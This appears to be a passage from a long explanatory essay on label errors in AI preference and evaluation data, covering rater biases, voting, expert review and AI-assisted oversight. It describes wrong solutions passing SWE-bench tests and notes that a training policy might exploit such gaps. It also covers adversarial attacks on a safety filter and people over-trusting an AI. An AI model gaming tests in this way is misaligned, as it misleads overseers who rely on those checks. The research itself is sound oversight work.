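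Without clear instructions, it is also hard to tell which patterns are mistakes. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that raters in MultiPref and PRISM tended to favor polite responses while voters on public comparison sites did not, and neither group is obviously wrong. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's chatbot comparison site, lists much the same biases as Lambert but attributes many of them to how people judge rather than to labeling errors.

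### Tired and distressed raters

Raters often get worse as they label more. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label more than 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. Over seven batches, agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 to 0.60. Two of the students also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which suggests they had stopped thinking about each tweet. Labeling speed did not predict disagreement. Fatigue may not fully explain the drop, because the time between different students' labels for the same tweet also grew in later batches, and agreement was lowest when that gap was more than a day.

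A rater's labels can get worse without the mistakes following a pattern. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a crowdworker who labeled about the first 120 of 200 images almost perfectly and then deteriorated sharply. If such a worker is clicking at random, the errors contain no pattern for a model to learn. Fatigue does more harm when tired raters fall back on a shortcut, such as picking the longer response.

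*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes one such shortcut. Raters under sustained distress, for example from reading about violence and self-harm, may start to favor responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If these raters produce a fraction f of the labels, and distress raises their chance of choosing such a response by δ, the chance across the whole dataset rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels from the same workforce would not remove the shift.

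Shared working conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

This arithmetic holds if its inputs are right, but they are illustrative. Journalists and researchers have documented disturbing material, heavy workloads and little support in content moderation and safety labeling, but there is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that distress changes these raters' choices and that it pushes them toward validating responses, but they offer no measurements showing either. Their most direct test would check whether a rater's preference for validating responses grows with exposure to disturbing prompts. That requires records on individual raters,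 which outsiders don't have.

### Telling a pattern from noise

A simple way to look for random error is to show raters some items twice without telling them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, did this with two people who were labeling passages, partly for whether the writing was annoying. On 80 hidden repeats, one person kept the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The first person's labels changed to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks more like wavering than a drift in one direction. But this test doesn't catch consistent mistakes, because a rater who always trusts a confident tone will give the same wrong label both times.

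Researchers can catch consistent mistakes by changing something that shouldn't affect the rater's answer, most simply by swapping the left and right responses. Wu recalls a classic psychology experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Researchers can also reword a response without changing its claims, or present it in another form. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people who heard responses read aloud were less sensitive to their length than people who read them.

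These tests show that something irrelevant affects labels, but not which labels are wrong. To find mistakes, developers need to compare a sample of the labels with the results of a slower check. The checker needs more time and better information, such as a search engine or the full record of what an agent did, and preferably shouldn't see the original label, which could sway the verdict. Developers can then test whether any feature of the prompt or response predicts the mistakes. Tone clearly predicted mistakes in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, where workers missed at least 43% of factual errors in cautious responses and 91% in assertive ones.

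A similar analysis without a slower check shows what a reward model favors but not which labels were mistaken. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 tag the responses in Anthropic's data for 19 features. The labels were supposed to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 included eloquence and a positive tone. The researchers then estimated each feature's "imprint", the number of points it added to a reward model's score with the other features and the prompt held constant.

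Harmlessness added 2.09 points after training on Anthropic's labels, whereas before it had subtracted 0.85. Eloquence added 0.81 points, down from 1.40. Most of the extra reward for eloquence therefore seems to have come from earlier training, and Anthropic's labels reduced it.

The reward model also scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. When the reward model disagreed with the human label both before and after this training, GPT-4 agreed with the human label only 34% of the time, compared with 86% when the reward model agreed both times. Some of the disputed labels are probably wrong, but the two AI models may also share a bias. Revel and colleagues found that some feature tags changed when a different AI model assigned them.

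Patterns in rater mistakes are harder to find in a very clean dataset. If 1% of labels are wrong, a check of 1,000 will turn up about ten mistakes. Without a length bias, each mistake would be equally likely to favor the longer or the shorter response. Nine or more of the ten would then favor the longer one only about 1% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence of a bias. Seven or more would do so about 17% of the time, so that result would be weak evidence, especially if the developer is testing dozens of features. Checking also can't reveal a link to a feature that nobody thought to measure.

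### When one response is clearly better

Raters are much more reliable when the choice is easy. The crowdworkers who missed most factual errors gave lower scores to responses meant for other prompts more than 97% of the time. In the image-labeling data that *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* uses, labelers averaged 94.9% accuracy, even counting those who failed attention checks.

Biases also have less effect on easy choices. The largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found was roughly enough to raise a 50% chance to 56%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a bias of that strength would lower a 97% chance only to about 96%. If two responses are equally agreeable, a bias toward agreement can't affect the choice, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found such ties in 40% to 70% of pairs, depending on the dataset. The remaining mistakes in easy comparisons are more likely to be slips, which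 are closer to random.

It is less clear how many comparisons are easy. GPT-4 found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two responses in 73% of the pairs that Revel and colleagues studied, which suggests that many of the comparisons were close.

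## What rater training, screening and majority voting achieve

Raters often take shortcuts to save time. Developers can remove some shortcuts by explaining the task better and watching how raters do it. The clearest example comes from two OpenAI projects, about a year apart, in which people judged summaries of Reddit posts.

### Raters who rewarded copying

In the earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Raters from the labeling company Scale AI saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. After 60,000 labels, the resulting models were what the researchers called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news.

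Raters preferred the copies to human-written summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. A crude alternative that just repeated the first three sentences of the text did slightly better on Reddit posts, beating the human-written summaries 97% of the time.

Raters had some good reason to prefer copying. The instructions told them to penalize made-up information and didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true to its source. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the copying models' Reddit summaries and 29 of their news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for models trained only to imitate human-written summaries. But accuracy doesn't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to what people had written. The researchers suspected, based on the results and not on observing raters, that some were mainly checking for copying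 because that is quick to do.

Scale's quality control was poorly suited to catching such a habit. To find careless workers, Scale mixed test items labeled by a few trusted raters into the real work. A worker who rewarded copying would pass if the trusted raters rewarded it too. The test items also came from the original model, so they looked less and less like the real work as training went on. Training used labels soon after they arrived, so a bad worker's labels could reach the reward model before Scale noticed them.

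Raters had no way to raise the alarm either. In another experiment, meant to produce cheerful text, a coding error reversed the reward while the researchers were asleep. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that. Following the instructions more carefully just made the model worse. The researchers suggested giving raters a way to stop training, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop the production line.

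### Closer training and monitoring

For the second project, Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements before they wrote the instructions. New raters received paid training, where they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement with them. They answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers. They paid raters by the hour rather than by the comparison.

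The researchers also changed the task so that raters first wrote down what they took each summary to mean, before seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once you know the story. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters. Most batches also included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries, so the researchers could check whether standards were drifting. Working in batches gave them time to find problems before a model trained on the labels.

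The agreement figures are hard to compare directly because guessing gives 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. The last two rows of the table correct for this as kappa does, using the agreement from guessing as the expected agreement. The 2019 paper gives two different figures for agreement between raters and researchers on Reddit posts.

| | Ziegler and colleagues, four options | Stiennon and colleagues, two options |
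|---|---|---|
| Researchers with each other | 61% | 73% |
| Raters with researchers | 38% or 46% | 77% |
| Researchers with each other, corrected for guessing | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Raters with researchers, corrected for guessing | 0.17 or 0.28 | 0.54 |

By this measure, the researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, while the raters went from far below the researchers' level to slightly above it. The 77% figure comes from one subset of the comparisons. Across all the training data, raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time, or 0.46 on this measure, which is still a large improvement.

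Simple extracts from Reddit posts also did badly with raters now, although in 2019 raters had preferred them to the human-written summaries almost every time. Stiennon and colleagues had picked their posts and human-written summaries more selectively, which may explain some of the change. On news articles, raters still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked this result themselves. Some of the 2019 preference for copied text, which looked like a shortcut, may therefore have been a fair judgment that the human-written summaries were poor.

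The effect of the better labels on the final model is harder to isolate, because the second project also used larger models and began reinforcement learning from a model already trained to imitate human-written summaries. In the 2019 experiments, that starting point alone cut copying from 71% to 6% for Reddit posts and from 98% to 30% for news, with no change in how raters worked.

Discarding suspect labels did not help. Leaving out workers who agreed less with the others did not make the reward model more accurate, and including labels that raters gave with low confidence was better than omitting them. One would expect this if the weaker raters' extra mistakes were mostly random. However, the researchers measured the reward model's accuracy against labels from the same workforce, so a mistake that all the raters shared would have counted as correct.

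Discussion had a much bigger effect than filtering. On the hardest comparisons, two researchers agreed about 65% of the time, but agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Some of that rise must come from one person spotting what the other had missed, and some from one person deferring to the other.

### Screening tests and reviewers

InstructGPT's raters had to judge a much wider range of requests, some of them about violence, sex or politics, so Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates before hiring them. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the answers with their own. Candidates also wrote sample responses, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.

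A test like this selects people who judge as the researchers do, so if the researchers have a blind spot, it favors candidates who share it. It doesn't necessarily select people who agree with each other. InstructGPT's screened raters agreed slightly less often than the unscreened group did.

For its HelpSteer datasets, Nvidia relied more on reviewing labels after raters gave them. For *HelpSteer* (2023), raters took a training course that ended with a test on 35 responses, and at least two people reviewed each set of scores. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), up to five people scored each response, and the developers kept the three scores closest together. They also had people review the scores twice and removed the work of raters they no longer trusted. Agreement between raters on helpfulness reached a weighted kappa of 0.706.

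Some of that agreement comes from the filtering itself. If five people each chose between two responses by flipping a coin, at least three would choose the same response, so keeping the three labels that agree most would always produce perfect agreement. HelpSteer2's scores ran from 0 to 4, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. For the newer HelpSteer3 data, Wang and colleagues also set stricter requirements for raters working on tasks outside general conversation and used specialists in some fields.

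Written guidance may have done more to change what raters paid attention to. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) told raters to focus on the substance of a response and asked them to explain their choices. A language model classified 90.1% of the explanations as mentioning qualities close to those the project wanted to measure, 5.9% as mentioning style, and 1.4% as mentioning matters related to sycophancy, such as whether the response echoed the user. The paper takes this as a sign that the guidance worked.

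These are only the reasons raters gave, and Wu's experiment showed how unreliable such reasons can be. A rater who has learned not to mention formatting may still be swayed by it. A better test would be to show raters the same content with and without the formatting, both before and after they read the guidance.

### An attempt at near-perfect reliability

The nonprofit Redwood Research tried careful labeling on a much simpler question. Its announcement, *Redwood Research’s current project*, described a language model that continues fan fiction and a filter that blocks any continuation in which someone gets hurt. The goal was that nobody could find a prompt with a noticeable chance of getting an injury past the filter. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), the team explains that it chose this task partly because people without special expertise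 could recognize failures.

Raters read three sentences of a story and one new sentence, then said whether the new sentence introduced an injury or made one worse. The injury had to follow from the most natural reading and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted. A longer document covered unusual cases. New raters had to match the researchers' answers on ten test snippets, and staff audited some of their later work. Most training snippets got only one label. For the main test set of 100,033 snippets, two people labeled each one and a more trusted auditor settled disagreements.

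The two raters disagreed on 391 snippets, or 0.39%. Kappa, which corrects for how rare injuries were, is still about 0.92, far above the unfiltered figures for preference data.

These counts also give a rough idea of how often a rater missed an injury. Suppose that every disagreement came from one rater missing a real injury, that raters missed injuries independently, and that the auditor was always right. The final labels contain 2,447 injuries. If each rater misses a share m, then

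2m / (1 + m) = 391 / 2,447

which gives m ≈ 8.7%. Two raters would both have missed about 19 further injuries, which then went into the test set as harmless. If some disagreements were false alarms, the miss rate was lower. If certain injuries were hard for everyone to spot, it was higher, and so was the number that nobody caught.

Redwood's first filter, trained on ordinary snippets and set to reject anything even slightly doubtful, missed two of the 2,447 known injuries. The team estimated that it cut the rate of injurious sentences from 2.4% to 0.003%. With so few misses, mistakes in the test labels may matter as much as mistakes by the filter. The filter was also trained on human labels, so it may well miss some of the same injuries that raters miss. If it missed all of the 19 or so injuries that both raters had overlooked, it made about 21 mistakes instead of two.

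The definition of an injury also left some cases unclear. The team found only one clear injury among the four snippets that at least one version of the filter misclassified. In another, someone tells a character, "You didn't look so good last time I saw you." The character could have been hurt, ill or drunk.

Next, contractors rewrote injurious snippets to get them past the filter, using software that suggested which words to change. In one example, a character promises to text about the weather if he manages to wound somebody, and the new sentence is a text message predicting snow. Raters disagreed on 10.2% of snippets in this part of the test data, 26 times as often as on ordinary ones.

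Feedback helped the contractors. At first, raters confirmed real injuries in only 40% of the contractors' rewrites and were unsure about another 30%. After the team showed contractors how raters had judged some of their work, the confirmed share rose to 70%.

Training on the rewritten snippets roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to fool the filter, but it didn't measurably reduce failures on ordinary text. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project and was first author of the 2019 summarization paper, said in episode 17 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2022) that the team had hoped for "many nines of reliability" but "we actually sort of didn't" get them. The filter held up better against the attacks it had trained on, but probably not against others.

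Labels do not seem to have been the main obstacle. The team thought many failures happened because its models were too small to understand the stories. It also had trouble measuring progress, since its best and worst filters differed by a single mistake on 100,000 snippets. Telling which was better would have required labeling far more text.

### What majority voting can remove

Another way to reduce errors is to ask several people and take the majority verdict. If each rater is right with probability a, and they make mistakes independently, a majority of three is right with probability

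a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

The first term covers cases where all three raters are right, and the second covers cases where exactly two are. If raters' errors are independent, 73% agreement implies that each rater is right roughly 84% of the time. A majority vote among three such raters is right 93.1% of the time. Five votes raise this to 96.8%, nine to 99.3%, and fifteen to 99.9%. With fifteen votes on each of 10,000 comparisons, about ten mistakes would remain.

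Voting improves real labels, as the summarization data showed, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons with the same effort.

The calculation changes if some comparisons mislead most people. Suppose 5% of comparisons contain something like a confidently stated falsehood, and each rater has a 30% chance of judging them correctly. On the other 95%, raters are right 84% of the time, as before. The table shows how many labels would be wrong in a set of 10,000.

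| Votes per comparison | Wrong among 9,500 ordinary comparisons | Wrong among 500 misleading ones | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,520 | 350 | 81.3% |
| 3 | 652 | 392 | 89.6% |
| 5 | 302 | 418 | 92.8% |
| 9 | 71 | 451 | 94.8% |
| 15 | 9 | 475 | 95.2% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 500 | 95.0% |

Voting almost eliminates mistakes on ordinary comparisons, but it makes the labels on misleading ones worse, because a single rater sometimes labels those correctly, while a large panel almost never does. Accuracy therefore stops rising at about 95% and falls slightly after fifteen votes.

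The mix of mistakes matters more than the total. Going from one vote to nine removes nearly three quarters of the wrong labels, but it raises the share that are on misleading comparisons from 19% to 86%. On those comparisons, the wrong response now wins 90% of the time instead of 70%, which gives a reward model a clearer pattern to learn.

### Counting votes that aren't independent

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much correlated votes are worth:

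effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of raters and ρ is the correlation between any two raters' errors. ρ is 0 if one rater's mistake tells you nothing about another's, and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. The formula gives the number of independent judgments whose average would vary as much as the average of n correlated ones. If ρ is 0.3, nine votes are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

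This formula can still overstate what majority voting achieves, because it uses one correlation for all comparisons. In the example with misleading comparisons, the correlation between two raters' errors is only about 0.09, which puts the limit at eleven effective votes. Eleven independent raters with the same average accuracy would get over 99% of labels right. The true limit on accuracy is 95%, because the correlation is concentrated in the comparisons where most people are wrong.

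Developers can also give better raters more weight. The best-known method comes from the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. It estimates the correct labels and each rater's reliability together, without an answer key:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the correct label.
2. For each rater, count how often they give each answer when the presumed correct label is A and when it is B.
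3. Use these rates to recalculate how likely each label is to be correct, so that more reliable raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

For a rater with accuracy a on both labels, the weight is the natural logarithm of a/(1 − a), which is about 2.9 for someone who is right 95% of the time and 0.85 for someone who is right 70% of the time. If one 95% rater picks A and two 70% raters pick B, a simple majority picks B, but the weighted vote picks A by 2.9 to 1.7. A has a 78% chance of being correct, assuming that both answers were equally likely at the start.

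The method can also handle raters who make one kind of mistake more often than another. If a rater misses half of all injuries but never reports one that isn't there, their "yes" is conclusive and their "no" is only weak evidence.

Dawid and Skene's method assumes, however, that raters' errors are independent once you know the correct label. When six of nine raters believe the same falsehood, the method treats their votes as six separate pieces of evidence. If all nine have the example's average accuracy of 81.3%, the method would give the wrong answer a 98.8% chance of being correct.

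The method can also penalize raters for being right when most others are wrong. Suppose a tenth rater in the example never makes a mistake. This rater would disagree with the majority of the other nine on about 5% of comparisons, and the method would begin by counting each disagreement as the tenth rater's error. Later rounds can correct a few of these wrong verdicts, but they have little evidence to go on when most raters agree on the same wrong answer. Developers can address this by including questions with known answers, as Redwood and Scale did, provided that whoever wrote the answers didn't make the same mistakes.

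### What these methods cost

Majority voting treats every disagreement as having one right answer, so it can erase legitimate differences as well as errors. Zhang and colleagues found low agreement among raters in MultiPref (a weighted kappa of 0.268), and most disagreements involved matters such as style and vague requests.

Suppose 30% of people reasonably prefer the shorter of two answers. If a developer asks one random person, the shorter answer wins 30% of the time. If the developer asks nine people and keeps only the majority's choice, the shorter answer wins about 10% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting gap in reward between the two answers grows from 0.85 points to 2.2, so the preference for the longer answer looks much stronger than it is. Developers can avoid this by recording how many people chose each answer.

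Screening raters for consistency can tilt the result too, as it did in Ghafouri and colleagues' data on harmful requests.

Written guidelines can also introduce errors. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) warns that unclear instructions can introduce systematic bias into labels and then into the model. Clear instructions can do the same if their writers overlooked something. In 2019, a rater could follow OpenAI's instructions perfectly and still reward copying. A mistake in the guidelines reaches every rater who reads them, and the most careful raters repeat it most reliably, so more training increases both agreement and error.

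Even the answer options can cause this kind of mistake. Redwood's raters could normally choose "unsure", but because of a misunderstanding with a vendor, the main test set lacked that option. The team then removed it from the rewritten snippets too, for consistency. Raters labeled many borderline cases as injuries, and adding a second rater couldn't fix this because every rater had the same two options.

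Raters may also hand the work to an AI tool. This is tempting when the task is long and dull, and especially when it requires written reasons, which a chatbot can produce in seconds. If several raters use the same chatbot, the developer may mistake its repeated opinion for several independent ones.

For example, suppose that four of nine raters paste every comparison into the same chatbot, which is right 84% of the time, as the raters are. The accuracy of the majority vote falls from 99.3% to 90.7%, which is worse than that of three raters working independently. The usual quality checks could easily miss this, because the four would do as well as anyone on test questions and would always agree with each other.

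## What expert review, more time and AI assistance achieve

When most raters make the same mistake, a majority vote can't correct it, but someone who knows the subject or has an hour to look things up sometimes can. Developers therefore hire doctors, lawyers and engineers to judge difficult material, and researchers are testing whether AI models can help people check the work of other AI models.

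### Specialists judging their own field

OpenAI carefully organized the grading for GDPval, a test of how well AI models do the work of 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Experts in the same occupation then compared work by people and AI models, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and graders explained their choices in detail.

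Two GDPval graders agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Random verdicts would score slightly over 50% by this measure. OpenAI's hired raters had agreed about as often when judging summaries of Reddit posts, which takes minutes. The GDPval tasks were much harder, and graders also weighed style and layout, on which professionals can reasonably differ, so the disagreements aren't all errors. But spending an hour of an expert's time on a label doesn't guarantee that another expert would give the same one.

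Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. As models improve, the same experts, given the same hour, will probably agree less. At an hour per judgment, 10,000 comparisons with five checkers each would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of one person's work, which is double the earlier estimate.

OpenAI's medical test, HealthBench, involved 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. For part of the test, physicians read a chatbot's reply and decided whether it met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The 77.5% agreement rate is higher than GDPval's, but physicians said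 "met" 77% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of roughly 0.37.

Dropping unreliable physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences in physicians' strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case or on momentary lapses, which the data can't separate. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points.

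Better information might help somewhat more. A separate panel of physicians marked which prompts were ambiguous or lacked context, and those prompts had about 2.5 times the odds of a split. Prompts with genuine medical uncertainty had no more splits than prompts without it. However, the marks explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding the missing details would not resolve most splits.

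Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad replies but were divided over borderline ones. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a similar result from ordinary medical work, in which pathologists reached 75% concordance on breast biopsies overall but only 48% on a borderline category called atypia.

### Errors that got past careful checkers

Agreement can't reveal mistakes that experts share, but later audits of reference data sometimes can. One well-known case is PRM800K, a large OpenAI dataset in which people marked each step of an AI model's solutions to mathematics problems as positive, neutral or negative. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes how the team checked its raters:

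1. Candidates labeled 30 problems for which researchers had already marked the wrong steps. They had to match the researchers at least 75% of the time.
2. In each of ten rounds, the team mixed 10 to 20 more such problems into the regular work.
3. The team removed raters whose quality slipped too far and wrote teaching material about common mistakes.

Raters also knew the correct final answer to every problem, which can expose a misunderstanding. Even so, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic verifiers, reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong. It cites *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which relies on a comment on the dataset's GitHub page. *DeepSeekMath* doesn't say whether the 20% refers to steps or whole solutions. The dataset has nearly 11 labels per solution, so if a fifth of the solutions contain one wrong label each, under 2% of the labels are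 wrong. If a fifth of all labels are wrong and the errors are independent, a typical solution has only about a 9% chance of having no wrong label.

A substantial error rate is plausible for two reasons. Candidates could qualify as raters by matching the researchers on 23 of 30 problems. To make the labels more useful, the team also gave raters mostly solutions that reached a wrong answer but that its current reward model rated highly.

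SWE-bench Verified shows how a check can miss a kind of mistake it wasn't designed to find. It is a set of real programming tasks, each with tests that decide whether a solution works. Professional developers screened the tasks for OpenAI, looking mainly for unclear descriptions and for tests that would reject good solutions. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment that looked for tests that accept wrong solutions. An attacker who could make repeated attempts found a wrong solution that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Ordinary solutions may never hit the gaps in the tests, so this figure isn't the share of passing solutions that are wrong, but a policy in training also makes repeated attempts and might find the gaps as the attacker did.

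The same survey reports wrong reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, an older programming test, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample from a dataset of database queries.

Selecting questions that are hard for AI models also tends to select flawed ones. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of correct and faulty solutions for research on checking AI. Its expert reviewers judged only 222 of 319 medical exam questions, all selected to be difficult for AI models, unambiguous and ready to use. In the same kind of review, 120 of 192 solutions to questions about Lojban, an invented language, passed, as did all 190 items in a mathematics set. A model is especially likely to "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong, so the share of flawed questions is probably higher among the selected medical questions than in the exam set as a whole.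 Developers who assign their most careful labelers to the cases that are hardest for models can likewise expect a higher share of flawed cases.

### When the work is harder than the reviewer can check

Expert review works well when recognizing a right answer is easier than producing one. A mathematician may need days to find a proof but only an hour to check it, and a doctor can spot a dangerous dose in a treatment plan that took someone else an afternoon to write. In both cases, the reviewer can test the answer without relying on the author's word.

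When the work goes beyond what reviewers know, they have to rely on indirect evidence. They can check whether the argument is consistent, whether it cites sources and how often the author has been right before, but a wrong answer can pass all of these tests.

Results from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, suggest that models can quickly surpass their reviewers. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* that doctors could improve the answers of models available in September 2024 by editing them. By April 2025, newer models scored higher than doctors without any editing. GPT-4.1 graded the answers and was also one of the models that outscored doctors, though it applied criteria that physicians had written.

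Researchers have measured the effect of difficulty more precisely for AI checkers. Gupta and Joshi describe one that judged answers without an answer key. The same checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger models. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Human experts may do better, but their error rate on easy work doesn't show how often they err on hard work either.

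### Checking a model that is usually right

A reviewer who can't judge an answer directly may trust a model with a good record. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments on this problem and later published a shorter account, *Confirmation Bias* (2026). Participants answered two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban. They knew that the AI model's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The model was right on 75% of the questions.

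In the preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They guessed first and then questioned GPT-3.5, spending about seven minutes per question. Half of them also read arguments that the model had written for both answers.

Participants in the main experiment had much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes checking it online without other AI tools. Half also got six research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its own answer. Participants earned $17.50 per question, and those in the second of two waves earned another $15 for each correct answer.

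| Who answered | Share correct |
|---|---|
| **Preliminary experiment** | |
| People alone | 55% |
| People questioning GPT-3.5 | 69% |
| The same, after reading arguments for both answers | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |
| **Main experiment** | |
| Ten people with web search and no AI | 73% |
| People checking GPT-4's answer online | 74% |
| The same, with suggested research questions | 73% |
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |

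In the main experiment, about 1,700 hours of research produced labels no more accurate than accepting every GPT-4 answer would have been. The overall figures also don't show how people did when the model was wrong, which matters most for careful labeling. In the preliminary experiment, each participant got one question that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly. They answered it correctly 72 times out of 192 (37.5%), below the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

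Not all of those 72 successes came from good checking. In 20 cases, GPT-3.5 switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues credited 40 participants with catching the model in a contradiction, combining clues from several questions, or both. By that count, participants corrected about 21% of the model's mistakes through their own probing.

In the main experiment, after doing their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Their written explanations suggest this was partly because many took a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the model. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." The suggested research questions didn't solve this problem, partly because, in experts' judgment, only 39% of them were likely to lead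 a non-expert toward the right answer.

Of the ten people who worked without AI, two got nearly 90% right, more than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two did little better than chance. Their results suggest that some people could have found many of GPT-4's errors by themselves, though the group is too small to show that people do better without AI.

These participants weren't experts in the subjects, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker in experts. It may also be weaker when raters compare two responses with different answers, since neither is marked as the model's choice. But if both responses contain the same false claim, raters have just as much reason to believe it.

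### An earlier success reexamined

These results seem to conflict with a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone, which the researchers credited to participants' careful questioning. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts for MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, and found that more questioning was associated with worse results. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none.

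Harder questions probably led both to longer conversations and to more mistakes, so the extra questions needn't have done any harm. But the pattern fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise trusting the model. Suppose that a person knows a share k of the answers, the model is right with probability m, and the two are independent. The strategy is then right with probability

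k + (1 − k)m

which exceeds the model's own accuracy by k(1 − m). If k is 20% and m is 75%, the person adds 5 percentage points without ever finding a flaw in the model's reasoning. If the model improves to 99%, the same person adds 0.2 points. A team of people and models can therefore look impressive today and still provide little protection against a better model's mistakes.

Bowman and colleagues' other test used long stories that participants didn't have time to read in full. In it, they found no link between questioning and accuracy. The simple strategy wouldn't have worked in that test, so it can't explain all of their results.

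### Where assistance helps

Assistance works better when people bring something the model lacks. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues, who reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. But when people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to beat both.

Another option is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. This gives the judge a reason to look for flaws in each answer. In studies by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser. But the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so always trusting it would have been no better than guessing. Real models are right more often, so it is harder to improve on simply trusting them. Recchia and colleagues knew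 of no published test in which human judges did better with any such method than by reading a leading model's own preferred answer.

Even so, there is some evidence that opposing arguments help judges catch a model's errors. In the preliminary experiment, participants who read arguments for both answers were significantly more accurate on the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong. Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 with weak AI models as judges. A team that wants very few wrong labels might reasonably accept a method with no benefit on average if it catches more of the model's errors. Theorists have also designed debate protocols that tolerate a limited share of human mistakes.

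Other researchers give raters an AI assistant that points out possible flaws. In *Scalable Oversight*, a 2024 talk, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind described an assistant that searches the web and writes a fact-checking report. Her team's raters knew less about fact-checking than the assistant, and the assistant was worse at it than expert fact-checkers. Bridgers explained that an assistant can raise raters' overall accuracy but make them less accurate than they would be alone when the assistant is wrong. Her team was experimenting with showing the evidence without a verdict, giving reasons for opposing verdicts, and changing the kind of help according to the assistant's confidence. The talk gave no results, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than that these methods solve it.

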